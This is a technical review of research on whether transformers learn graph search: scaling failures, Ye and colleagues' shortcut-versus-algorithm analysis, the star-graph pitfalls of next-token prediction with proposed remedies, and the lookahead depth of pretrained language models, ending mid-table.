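Training sometimes produces transformers that can search graphs of several dozen vertices, but it succeeds less often as the graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues measured this decline and concluded that making transformers bigger is unlikely to give them a robust ability to search. Ye and colleagues studied models that learn their training graphs almost perfectly by a shortcut and then fail on other graphs. They traced this failure to the training data and largely fixed it by changing the data. Such shortcuts don't explain the failure on larger graphs, where models don't learn even the training graphs.

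### Fewer successful runs as graphs grow

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. They used their balanced graphs, in which every lookahead is equally common, and raised the maximum size from 9 to 49 vertices. For each size they trained 14 models with different random seeds, each on 236 million examples. A run counted as successful if its accuracy on the training graphs reached 99.5%. As the graphs grew, the share of successful runs fell towards zero, and even the best successful runs made larger errors on new graphs.

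A lack of layers cannot explain why training fails on larger graphs. In path merging, each layer can double the distance covered, so eight layers can cover up to 128 edges. The longest possible path in a 49-vertex graph without cycles has only 48 edges.

There is no fixed graph size beyond which training always fails. The six-layer model described earlier learned graphs of up to 41 vertices almost perfectly, but it saw 883 million examples, nearly four times as many as each scaling run. It also averaged over 1,024 examples for each update of its weights, while the scaling runs used only 256 because memory was limited. Dividing the examples by the batch size gives about 860,000 updates for the successful model and 920,000 for each scaling run, so the successful model made slightly fewer updates, but each was less noisy. The scaling results show what a model usually learns on a particular training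 budget, and a different budget might change the graph size at which training fails.

Larger graphs make the prompt longer, give the model more vertex numbers to tell apart, and require a deeper search. A graph of 9 vertices has room for a lookahead of up to 4, and one of 49 vertices has room for up to 24. If every lookahead that fits is equally common, the average rises from 2.5 to 12.5. Because these changes happen together, the experiment cannot show which of them harms training.

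How the graph is written seems to matter less. In another version, Saparov and colleagues replaced each edge with a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and asked for the next step of a proof. Training again became harder as the graphs grew from 6 to 30 vertices.

### Wider models on graphs of the same size

To test whether larger models learn more easily, the researchers kept the maximum graph size at 31 vertices and varied the model's width. They trained four seeds of each model size, from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a plateau where the loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 1. But they did not reliably need fewer examples to leave the plateau and learn the task.

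The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct vertex. A model that divides its probability equally among three candidates has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1, and one that divides it equally between two has a loss of about 0.7. A model that has learned which vertices follow the start, but not which of them leads to the goal, should therefore have a loss near 1. If this explains the observed losses, the larger models learned the easier task of identifying the candidates faster but gained no clear advantage in searching for the goal.

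These results show that a modest increase in width does not solve the problem, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of size in general. The largest model was more than a thousand times smaller than a language model with 70 billion parameters. Every model also used the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, although the best rate often depends on width. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that search might emerge in much larger models. They add that looped architectures might help, as might a curriculum that trains a model on easy examples before hard ones.

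### Writing out the steps

Saparov and colleagues also tried two tasks that split the search into smaller steps, so the model does not have to complete it in one forward pass.

In the depth-first task, the prompt contains the graph and a correct list of the vertices visited so far, and the model adds one more. In the two-arm graph from earlier, the list might be 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the model would have to add 2. The model only has to find an unvisited child of the current vertex or, if there is none, go back to an earlier vertex that has one, so the task does not require working out in advance which arm leads to the goal. The generator supplies the earlier steps, so they contain none of the model's own mistakes.

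Three-layer models learned this task at every graph size tested, up to 47 vertices, which suggests that the number of layers does not have to grow with the graph. Training still became harder on larger graphs. When the maximum was fixed at 35 vertices, larger models learned from fewer examples but used more computation in total, because each example required more.

Better training data did fix one problem with the depth-first task. Ordinary random graphs rarely require a search to backtrack far, and a seven-layer model trained on them was 84% accurate when it had to backtrack past one vertex and 15% accurate when it had to backtrack past 15. When the researchers inserted blank tokens at random between the visited vertices in the training prompts, accuracy rose to 100% for one vertex and 87% for 15. The scaling runs already contained every backtracking distance equally often, so a shortage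 of long backtracks cannot explain why larger graphs were difficult.

The other task, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The model first selects a visited vertex that has an unvisited child, then infers one of that vertex's unvisited children. If the search has followed 1→6 and 6→7, the model may select 1 or 7. If it selects 1, it must infer 2. Four-layer models had increasing trouble as the graphs grew to 45 vertices, and increasing model size did not make the task easier to learn.

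| Task | Layers when graph size varied | Graph sizes | Graph size when model size varied | Parameters, excluding embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next vertex on the path | 8 | 9 to 49 | 31 | 0.9 to 60.4 million |
| Depth-first search | 3 | 11 to 47 | 35 | 0.4 to 47.2 million |
| Selection-inference | 4 | 13 to 45 | 45 | 3.2 to 40.3 million |

On large graphs, the models did well at selection and poorly at inference. This is surprising because inference requires only looking up the edges that leave the given vertex and checking which ones lead to a new vertex. Neither operation needs more sequential steps in a larger graph, so at least part of the difficulty must come from something other than long paths, perhaps from matching one vertex number against many others.

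### Near-perfect on random graphs, near zero on two chains

In the first experiment of Ye and colleagues, a two-layer transformer learned to identify which vertices are connected in random graphs with near-perfect accuracy, but scored near zero on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains or two fully linked groups. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every pair of vertices. The training set contained a billion undirected graphs of 20 vertices, each used once, in which every possible edge had an 8% chance of appearing.

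To find out whether two layers are enough for the chains, the researchers analysed a simplified design called a disentangled transformer. It has only attention layers, and it stores each layer's output beside the earlier ones instead of adding them together. Let A be the adjacency matrix defined earlier, and let I be the identity matrix, which has a 1 only for each vertex paired with itself. The model computes

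h_0 = [I, A]

h_ℓ = [h_(ℓ−1), (1/n) · ReLU(h_(ℓ−1) W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1)ᵀ) · h_(ℓ−1)]

where n is the number of vertices, W_ℓ holds the trained weights of layer ℓ, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At the end, the model adds up all the stored matrices and predicts a path wherever the total is positive.

If every W_ℓ is an identity matrix, the first layer multiplies three copies of A, so the highest power it produces is A³. The second layer does the same with A³ and produces A⁹. After L layers, the highest power is A^(3^L). An entry of A^k counts the walks of k steps between two vertices, including walks that stay in place for some steps, so it is positive exactly when the vertices are at most k edges apart.

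Without its arrows, the two-arm graph is a single chain:

5 – 4 – 3 – 2 – 1 – 6 – 7 – 8 – 9

The vertices with positive entries spread out from each row as follows.

| Highest power | Row 1 | Row 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A (input) | 1, 2, 6 | 4, 5 |
| A³ (one layer) | 1 to 4, 6 to 8 | 2 to 5 |
| A⁹ (two layers) | all nine | all nine |

For example, the entry of A³ for vertices 1 and 3 is 3 because a three-step walk between them must stay in place once, at any of three points. Vertices 5 and 9 are eight edges apart, so detecting their connection takes two layers.

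The final answer would not help a model choose between 2 and 6, since every vertex in this chain is connected to every other. The intermediate result A³ could help, because row 2 has a positive entry for the goal, 5, and row 6 does not. But Ye and colleagues never had their models choose a next step.

The researchers also prove that this reach cannot be extended if the weights are never negative. For any such weights and a large enough number of vertices, the L-layer model makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. The proof has two cases. If some layer links two vertices in disconnected parts of a graph, the model wrongly predicts a path between them. If no layer ever does this, information can spread at most three times as far with each layer. The researchers call 3^L the model's capacity.

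The training results match the theorem. Two-layer simplified models were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27. Neither was reliable beyond its limit, even though the researchers did not force the weights to stay non-negative. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges. The longest path in a chain of ten vertices is also 9 edges, so the original model failed on graphs that it had enough layers to solve.

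### An algorithm and a shortcut in the same weights

Renumbering a graph's vertices doesn't change its connections. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer respects this symmetry and has no negative weights, then each W_ℓ consists of square blocks of the form aI + bJ, where J is a matrix of ones and each block has its own numbers a and b. The models' weights weren't restricted to this form, but training brought them close to it.

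The two numbers do very different things. Applied to the adjacency matrix, one block gives vertices i and j the score

a · Σ_k A_ik A_jk + b · d_i d_j

where d_i is the number of edges at vertex i plus one. The sum after a is positive only if i and j share a neighbour or are neighbours themselves. Repeated over several layers, this part computes the matrix powers that solve the task, so the researchers call it the algorithmic channel. The part after b ignores who is linked to whom and gives a high score to any two vertices that both have many edges. They call it the heuristic channel. It is often right on random graphs, where well-connected vertices tend to belong to the same large cluster.

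The shortcut fails when the edge between 1 and 6 is removed from the chain, which splits the graph into vertices 1 to 5 and vertices 6 to 9. Vertices 3 and 7 are now in different parts, but each has two neighbours, so their shortcut score is 3 × 3 × b, or 9b. Vertices 1 and 5 are in the same part but have only one neighbour each, so their score is 2 × 2 × b, or 4b. The shortcut therefore scores the disconnected pair as more likely to be connected.

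During training, the pressure on the shortcut depends on the difference between a penalty and a reward:

Σ_(disconnected pairs) D_ij − Σ_(connected pairs) ((1 − p_ij) / p_ij) · D_ij

Here p_ij is the probability the model assigns to a path between i and j, and D_ij is how much a stronger shortcut would raise that pair's score. Training weakens the shortcut when the sum is positive and strengthens it when the sum is negative. A connected pair's weight in the sum is 9 if the model assigns it a probability of 10%, 1 at 50%, and almost 0 at 99%.

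Early in training, the model gives low probabilities to most connected pairs, so both channels grow. In a one-layer model trained on graphs of eight vertices, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. The model then becomes confident about the easy pairs, so they contribute little to the reward. Disconnected pairs still add to the penalty, and the shortcut channel shrinks while the algorithmic channel keeps growing.

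Connected pairs that are too far apart for the model disrupt this process. The algorithmic channel adds nothing to their scores, so their probabilities stay low and their weight in the sum stays high. Only the shortcut can raise those scores, and a connected graph has no disconnected pairs to penalise the shortcut. A training set with many connected graphs of diameter above 3^L therefore rewards the model for counting edges, even though the same model could solve graphs of smaller diameter exactly.

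The theorem that the shortcut disappears assumes that the penalty is greater than the reward at the solution where training ends, so it does not prove that a particular dataset will remove the shortcut. The case for changing the data is based mainly on experiments.

### Training only on graphs within capacity

The remedy is to remove every training graph whose diameter exceeds 3^L. In the one-layer model, this raised the algorithmic channel's share of the weights, measured by their squared size, to nearly 100%. Ye and colleagues then repeated their first experiment with a standard two-layer transformer, this time removing random graphs of diameter above 9. The new model solved the two-chain graphs that the original had failed on and did better on the two fully linked groups. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that the discarded graphs had caused the failure.

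Not every graph beyond the model's capacity has to be removed. With a small proportion of them left in, the one-layer model was still perfect on two-chain graphs as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than about 90% of the weights.

Removing too many long graphs causes a different problem. A one-layer model, which has a capacity of 3, solved the shorter test chains but not the longer ones when its training graphs had diameters of at most 2. With diameters up to 4, it had trouble with both. A maximum of 3 gave the best overall results. The training set needs graphs at the limit of the model's capacity and few or none beyond it.

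This second requirement matters for deeper models. A graph of 20 vertices has a diameter of at most 19, which is within the three-layer capacity of 27. Yet Ye and colleagues report that adding layers in their first experiment did not help the models solve the chains. They conclude from their tests of the diameter limit that extra depth alone does not produce the algorithm. A path of length 27 needs 28 vertices, so 20-vertex graphs cannot provide examples at that capacity. But the test chains had paths of only 9 edges, and it is not clear why a model should need examples of length 27 to learn those. The capacity rule works well for the shallow models they tested most closely but is less certain for deeper ones.

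### Does capacity explain the failures on larger graphs?

Examples beyond the model's capacity do not seem to explain why training fails on larger graphs. An eight-layer model in the simplified design has a capacity of 6,561, and even path merging, which grows more slowly by doubling, covers 128 edges. None of the graphs in the scaling runs of Saparov and colleagues came close to either limit, so no training examples exceeded capacity and rewarded a shortcut.

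The need for examples at the limit does not explain the results either. By that rule, graphs of 49 vertices should have been better training data than graphs of 9 because they are closer to the limit, but they were harder to learn.

The transformer that Ye and colleagues first trained was almost perfect on graphs like those in its training data but wrong on graphs of another kind. Most of the eight-layer models trained on the largest graphs, by contrast, never reached 99.5% accuracy even on their training data. A shortcut can explain why a model that does well in training fails on other kinds of graphs, but it can explain a plateau in training only if it also prevents the model from finding a better solution.

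Saparov and colleagues designed the balanced graphs to make shortcuts useless. Their generator hides the start vertex by adding a chain of vertices that leads into it. It then adds vertices with up to three parents and three children each, attaching them most often to vertices that already have many edges. A few vertices therefore end up with many edges for reasons unrelated to the goal, so a model that only counted edges should do poorly on these graphs.

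This removes the shortcuts the designers anticipated, but others may remain. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a stricter test. Each example contains a random tree of 20 vertices and a copy with its vertices renumbered. The model receives the root of one tree and two candidate vertices, one in that tree and one at the matching position in the other, and must pick the one the root can reach. Both candidates have the same depth and the same numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, so those features cannot reveal the answer. Scaling runs on graphs like these would show more clearly whether leftover shortcuts contribute to the plateau.

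The training data did cause one of the earlier failures. Saparov and colleagues trained a model on ordinary random graphs, which were too easy because few required a long search. By contrast, many of the training graphs in Ye and colleagues' first experiment were too hard.

### When part of the graph gives no clue

A better explanation for the plateau may be that the model gets no credit for finding part of a long path. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied this problem in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), using a task similar to the puzzle of one cycle or two. The model has to decide whether two vertices are connected in a graph that is either one cycle of 2n vertices or two cycles of n. When they are connected, they are always n edges apart. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the model gains no information about the answer until it combines at least n of them.

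The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on 512 new examples per step. The number of steps needed to learn the task rose steeply with n, and the smallest model failed to learn it within 100,000 steps once n reached 7 (14 vertices). By contrast, a transformer was more than 80% accurate on random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges after about 2,000 steps, but the researchers present evidence that it used shortcuts such as counting edges.

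Similarly, any two of the eight edges in the two-arm graph give no clue whether to choose 2 or 6. Each arm has three steps after the first, so at least one of these later steps includes neither of the two edges. Swapping the ends of the arms at that step would leave the two edges unchanged but move the goal to the other arm. Because vertex numbers are assigned randomly, both versions are equally likely. With longer arms, the model would have to combine even more edges.

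Abbe and colleagues define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token appears in the prompt, gives some information about the answer. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if this number stays constant as the input grows. They prove only one case, in which training fails on a variant with three cycles, under specific assumptions about the starting weights and the training method.

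This account fits the plateau well if the models at that stage can identify the start's neighbours but cannot choose between them. It also suggests that removing shortcuts can make training harder. A shortcut leads to wrong answers on unusual graphs, but it provides an early improvement that training can build on. Without shortcuts, a model may not improve until it has learned most of a working search.

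The conjecture cannot be the whole explanation. A third or more of the balanced examples in a 9-vertex graph, and a few even in a 49-vertex graph, have a lookahead of 1 or 2, so a model can solve them using a handful of edges. A model can therefore easily do better than chance on the whole mixture, and the conjecture does not rule this out. Those short examples may be why Saparov and colleagues could train a model to a lookahead of 20, while the 10-million-parameter model in the cycle experiment failed at a distance of 7. The conjecture also does not easily explain the trouble with inference in large graphs, because the answer depends on one edge and a list of visited vertices.

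### More scale or better data

Training data can determine whether a transformer learns an algorithm or a shortcut. Ye and colleagues changed only the training graphs and got a model that solved the chains. In the depth-first task, blank tokens had a similarly large effect on backtracking. But these experiments do not show that the balanced data were wrong for the larger graphs, and the capacity rule gives no reason to think so.

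The evidence that scale will not help is also limited. Saparov and colleagues tested models with up to 60.4 million parameters, using four seeds per size and one maximum graph size, and found no benefit from greater width. This is a good reason not to expect a quick gain from a somewhat larger model, but their broader prediction, that future transformers will not solve the task with standard training, goes well beyond these results.

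Changing the order of the training examples is a third option, and it best fits the idea that partial credit is missing. A model could learn to look two steps ahead before it sees graphs that require twenty. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses such a curriculum for an agent that explores a tree one move at a time. The agent trains on trees of depth 1 until its success rate is high enough, then moves to trees of depth 2. The theory predicts that the agent learns a depth-first search that also works on deeper trees, under simplifying assumptions about the embeddings and with most of the weights frozen in the second stage. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* also relies on a special curriculum to prove that training can find depth-first search.

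In both results, the model searches over many moves, and the rule for the next move stays the same as the tree gets deeper. A search within one forward pass has to combine more edges as the lookahead grows, so a curriculum may be less effective there. Researchers could test this by raising the lookahead gradually while keeping the number of vertices fixed. Adding irrelevant vertices at a fixed lookahead would test the other possible cause. The poor results on inference suggest that the added vertices alone would make training harder.

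## Why next-token training fails on star graphs

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that next-token training can fail even on a star graph with nine vertices, which started a debate about whether such training can teach a model to plan. An older criticism was that errors build up as a model generates text. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has a more than 86% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens, and it then continues from that mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan pointed out that this criticism assumes training has already produced an accurate next-token predictor. On star graphs, training did not produce one, and the models went wrong at the first step.

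G(d, l) is a star graph with d arms and l vertices on each arm, counting the centre. The two-arm graph from earlier is G(2,5).

### One hard prediction and three easy ones

In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of the answer from the true tokens before it, even where its own predictions would have been wrong. This is called teacher forcing. For the two-arm graph with start 1 and goal 5, the model makes four predictions.

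| True path so far | Correct next vertex | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A trace back from 5, to tell 2 from 6 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | The edge that leaves 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | The edge that leaves 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | The edge that leaves 4, or the goal copied from the prompt |

The model can predict each of the last three nodes with a single look-up in the edge list, without using the goal. The true path acts as a cue for this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

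Once the model has learned the shortcut, the three easy vertices contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The model can still improve only on the first vertex, and the loss there gives little indication of how. Tracing back from 5 to 2 takes three look-ups, and a model that has learned two of them predicts the first vertex no better than one that has learned none.

This is the same lack of partial credit that Abbe and colleagues studied with cycles. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that if each of k steps has C candidate operations, training may have to try up to C^k combinations to find one that works, or 10,000 for ten candidates and four steps. This assumes the model has to discover every step separately. On a star graph each step is the same look-up, and they acknowledge that a model inclined to repeat one operation would have only C possibilities to try.

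### Accuracy at the level of guessing

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, and trained Mamba, a recurrent model without attention. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one fixed shape, with vertex numbers drawn from a pool of 100, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of paths each model got exactly right.

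| Graph | Guessing an arm | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(2,5) | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| G(2,20) | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| G(5,5) | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| G(10,5) | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| G(20,5) | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

On every shape except G(20,5), the models fitted their training graphs almost perfectly, so they must have memorised which first vertex went with which graph. On G(20,5) they had trouble fitting even the training data, which explains why they scored worse than random guessing.

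To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the models a random neighbour of the start as if it were the true first vertex. On all graph shapes except G(20,5), the models followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

Removing the easy predictions does not help by itself. When GPT-2 Large was trained on the first vertex alone, it scored 50.2% on G(2,5) and 18.9% on G(5,5), about the same as guessing. The shortcut therefore does harm by making the later vertices useless as supervision, which the model needed to learn the first one. First-vertex training did work for Saparov and colleagues, whose models had no causal mask and trained on far more, and more varied, star graphs.

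### Reversing the path or hiding it

If the model writes the path backwards, as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, it avoids the hard choice. Only one edge leads into each vertex, so every prediction takes one look-up and teacher forcing does no harm. All three models then scored at least 96.2% on every shape up to G(10,5). GPT-2 Large reached 99.9% on G(20,5), where the other two scored zero. The architectures can evidently learn and carry out the look-ups.

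A second remedy, teacherless training, keeps the forward order but replaces the true path in the input with identical blank tokens. The model has to predict 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the prompt alone. It can copy the 5, find the 4 with one look-up, the 3 with two and the 2 with three, so predicting each earlier vertex trains the model to trace the path one step further back. Bachmann and Nagarajan saw signs of this order in GPT-2 Large on G(5,5), where accuracy rose first on the later vertices.

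With teacherless training, GPT-2 Large reached 99.9% accuracy on G(2,5), 99.0% on G(5,5) and 97.8% on G(10,5), but scored zero on G(2,20) and G(20,5). The small transformer solved only G(2,5), and Mamba solved none of them. Without the shortcut, most of these models could not fit even their training data.

### Too much help during training

Frydenlund (2024) repeated the experiment in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, using 2 million graphs with two to five arms and 11 runs per setting. The ordinary transformers all learned the reversed path but never the forward path. Frydenlund also proved that a transformer with a causal mask can express a solution. The proof is a solution written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers.

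That solution is complicated because the mask forces the model to use one rule for an edge that comes before its neighbour in the list and another for an edge that comes after it. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and put the start and goal before the graph, every run succeeded. But this format reveals the answer, because the correct first vertex is then at a fixed distance from the goal in the edge list.

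Overfitting also contributes to the difficulty. Each training graph normally appears with only one goal, so a model can associate the answer with irrelevant vertices. Frydenlund added copies of the same graph with other goals. A transformer with extra layers and no causal mask, trained to fill in hidden tokens, then succeeded in at least 91% of runs for every number of arms tested. The ordinary transformer overfitted less but still never learned the task.

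*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) trained eight-layer transformers with a causal mask on up to 100 million fresh graphs per run. The models failed to learn the standard task even with nine vertices, but each of the following changes made small graphs learnable.

- **Hiding part of the true path.** If the input hides vertex 2, the model cannot predict 3 by following one edge.
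- **Naming any vertex on the arm as the goal.** The model still writes the whole arm. If the prompt names 3, one look-up finds the 2, and if it names 4, two look-ups do.
- **Mixing arm lengths.** Short arms require only the first steps of the trace that long arms require.
- **Training on trees and testing on stars.** The model writes out the side branches before the branch with the goal, so it faces smaller versions of the same choice along the way.

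Frydenlund argues that all of these work by letting the model learn part of the trace before it has to learn the whole. In the standard task, supplying the true previous vertex gives the model too much information, because the edge list already pairs that vertex with the next one. He calls this adulterated supervision and blames it, rather than next-token prediction itself, for the failure.

The second and third changes are the best evidence for his view. They leave teacher forcing and the shortcut in place, yet the model still learns the first choice. Blocking the shortcut is unnecessary, then, if the data provide partial credit in some other way. This refutes the strong claim that next-token prediction cannot learn the task, but it is consistent with the original diagnosis that the model lacks supervision for the intermediate steps.

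The same explanation would cover the success of Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model, because its training trees had forks at many distances from the goal.

Frydenlund also argues that the hard part is not planning. In one variant, models first had to pair each vertex next to the start with the end of its arm. They learned which vertices were next to the start and which were ends, but usually could not match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching a pair requires following one arm through a shuffled list, without choosing between arms. But choosing an arm on a star graph consists of the same tracing, so the result shows that tracing is difficult, not that the difficulty is unrelated to planning.

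None of the changes kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous, within a range of two to five arms and 5 to 15 vertices per path. Frydenlund therefore considers the star graph a poor benchmark for new training methods, though researchers have continued to use it as one.

### What newer objectives add

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) proposes token-order prediction, which adds a second output layer that ranks upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. After the start of the two-arm path, the target order is 2, 3, 4, 5, and the vertices of the other arm get no score. The first position therefore gets a training signal for the vertices nearest the goal, which are the easiest to find.

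Another method trains the model to predict the next four tokens exactly, with a separate output module for each. On a five-vertex path, those tokens also include the goal. This method solved G(3,5) but scored 19.5% on G(5,5), while token-order prediction solved both. Zuhri and colleagues suggest that predicting exact tokens several steps ahead is too difficult to be a useful extra task. Both methods also solved G(3,3) and G(5,3), but on those graphs the right answer is just the vertex next to the goal.

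Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a prediction about the transformer's own activations. A small extra network takes the final-layer vector at one position and the true next token, and learns to predict the vector at the following position. It repeats this for several steps. The extra network has no access to the edge list, so the vector at vertex 1 must already contain the information that 3 follows 2 and 4 follows 3. In principle that vector could store both arms, but storing only the one that leads to the goal takes far less room. This method came close to 100% on G(2,10), G(5,5) and G(7,7), the last of which has 43 vertices.

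Latent lookahead uses extra computation both during training and when the model answers. In *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), the model feeds its final vectors back into its input for several steps before it writes a token, and training compares each of these vectors with a later token of the true answer. The paper reports no results on star graphs. On a task where the model decides which of two vertices is reachable from the start, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 91.8%. On 7 × 7 mazes it rose from 18.5% to 21.5%, or six more mazes solved in a test set of 200.

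A discrete diffusion model learns to restore sequences in which random tokens are hidden, and it can fill the gaps in any order. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which filled in the path backwards from near the goal, one look-up at a time. It needed far fewer examples than a next-token model as the graphs grew. This advantage vanished when both models had to output only the first vertex, so Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model had found a way to avoid looking ahead. *The Factorization Curse* had already found that models trained on a related objective, predicting hidden tokens from those on both sides, reliably solve star graphs.

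| Method | What training adds | Training graphs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacherless training, GPT-2 Large | Path vertices predicted without the true path | 200,000 | 99.0% on G(5,5), 0% on G(2,20) |
| Next four tokens | Exact tokens at four distances | 300,000 | 100% on G(3,5), 19.5% on G(5,5) |
| Token order | A ranking of upcoming tokens | 300,000 | 100% on G(3,5) and G(5,5) |
| Next-latent prediction | The model's own later vectors | 200,000 | Close to 100% on G(2,10), G(5,5) and G(7,7) |
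| Latent lookahead | Later tokens predicted from vectors fed back | No star graphs | 21.5% on 7 × 7 mazes |
| Discrete diffusion | Hidden tokens anywhere in the sequence | Up to 50 million | 99.96% of path vertices on G(2,20) |
| Next-token prediction that includes the edge list | The tokens of the graph itself | Up to 50 million | Above 95% on most star graphs |

### Why the results conflict

The last row of the table contradicts the original finding most directly. Trainin and colleagues trained an ordinary next-token transformer on up to 50 million different graphs, with a loss on the edge list as well as the path. It learned most of the graph shapes they tried, but failed when trained on the same number of graphs with a loss on the path alone. The amount of data therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Training on 100 million fresh graphs in Frydenlund's experiments did not make the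 standard task learnable either.

The researchers leave open why the edge list helps even though its order is random. One possible reason is that the end of the list is partly predictable. Suppose every edge of the two-arm graph except 3→4 has already appeared, and the model has just read the 3 that begins this last edge. It can predict the 4, because 4 is the only vertex besides the start that no edge has entered. To predict the 3 itself, it has to rule out 9, which also has no outgoing edge yet, by recognising that 9 already ends a full arm, and this requires the kind of tracing the path task needs. This explanation would also fit another finding, that the next-token model's activations strongly encode each vertex's distance from the centre.

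Smaller differences in setup also affect results. Teoh and colleagues found that the Belief State Transformer, an earlier design that encodes the sequence in both directions, began to fail on G(7,7). Its designers had reported better results with a pool of 50 vertex numbers and fresh graphs at every step. Teoh and colleagues used the original 200,000 graphs and 100 vertex numbers, whereas Zuhri and colleagues used 300,000 graphs and only 30 numbers. An earlier team had found that naming any vertex on the arm as the goal did not work. Frydenlund tried this under conditions close to the original ones and succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs, so a team that made a few attempts could easily have seen none succeed. The accuracies in the table are therefore a poor guide to which method is best.

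### One symmetrical graph or a general weakness

The failure is mainly a limit of one training setup on a graph that is unusually hard to learn from. Every arm has the same length, every training graph has the same shape, and the loss covers only the path, so the model never trains on an easier version of the choice it has to make. Relaxing any of these conditions can make the task learnable with next-token prediction. A model can also learn the first step on star graphs it has memorised in its weights.

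Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the problem extends beyond star graphs. A novelist has to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that it will later explain. A model in training sees both the conflict and the backstory before it predicts the resolution, so it might learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to plan for them. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. Unlike a star graph, text also contains many choices whose consequences appear after one or two steps.

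Some evidence suggests that next-token training has a milder weakness more generally. Teoh and colleagues tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on the same 500,000 problems reached 33.1% accuracy with next-token training, 57.3% when trained to predict several tokens ahead, and 58.7% with next-latent prediction. An early arithmetic step in Countdown can make the target unreachable, as a wrong first vertex does in a star graph.

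The gains are much smaller in language models. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text with next-latent prediction averaged 59.2% on multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.8% without it. Few of these questions require planning. School mathematics problems are a better test of it, and Zuhri and colleagues found that token-order prediction raised accuracy on them from 39.2% to 45.6% in a 1.8-billion-parameter model, but only from 53.5% to 55.6% in a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model did slightly worse with token-order prediction on harder competition problems.

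The remaining weakness is inefficiency. Trainin and colleagues observed that next-token models first learned to follow edges, then plateaued for a long time before learning to choose the correct arm. Larger models left the plateau after fewer examples, but none of the sizes they tried avoided it.

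## How far language models can search without writing anything down

Xu and colleagues extended the star-graph experiments to large pretrained language models to measure how many steps ahead they can search in one forward pass. The best model searched seven steps ahead. Several models could carry out longer searches than they could learn from training that showed them only the right answer.

### One arm length, one answer

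Each model outputs only the first vertex of the correct arm, so it cannot use the shortcut from teacher forcing, which works only on later vertices. Xu and colleagues used an OpenAI setting to turn off GPT-5.4's reasoning text.

They measure depth as the number of edges in an arm, so the two-arm graph from earlier has depth 4. The edges have no direction, so a model that works backward from the goal also has to avoid returning to the vertex it just left.

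Each training run uses graphs of one shape, with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 arms. The researchers start at depth 3. If a model succeeds, they reset it to its original weights and train it on depth 4, and so on until it fails.

Guessing is right half the time with two arms but only a tenth of the time with ten, so they convert accuracy into a skill score, where k is the number of arms:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

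Perfect accuracy gives 1 and guessing gives 0. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten.

A model counts as searching at a given depth if it beats guessing for at least one number of arms. If it gets n of N test graphs right, the researchers calculate the probability that a guesser would do at least as well:

P = Σ_(i=n to N) C(N, i) · (1/k)^i · (1 − 1/k)^(N−i)

The probability of reaching a model's score by guessing must be at most 1 in 100,000. With ten arms and 100 test graphs, a model needs at least 26 right answers, compared with an average of 10 from guessing.

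### Three steps, five steps, seven steps

The table shows the greatest depth at which each model passed this test. The prompted results come from the original models with three solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Graphs per training run | Depth when prompted | Depth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | – | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | – | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 3 | 4 |
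| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 7 | – |

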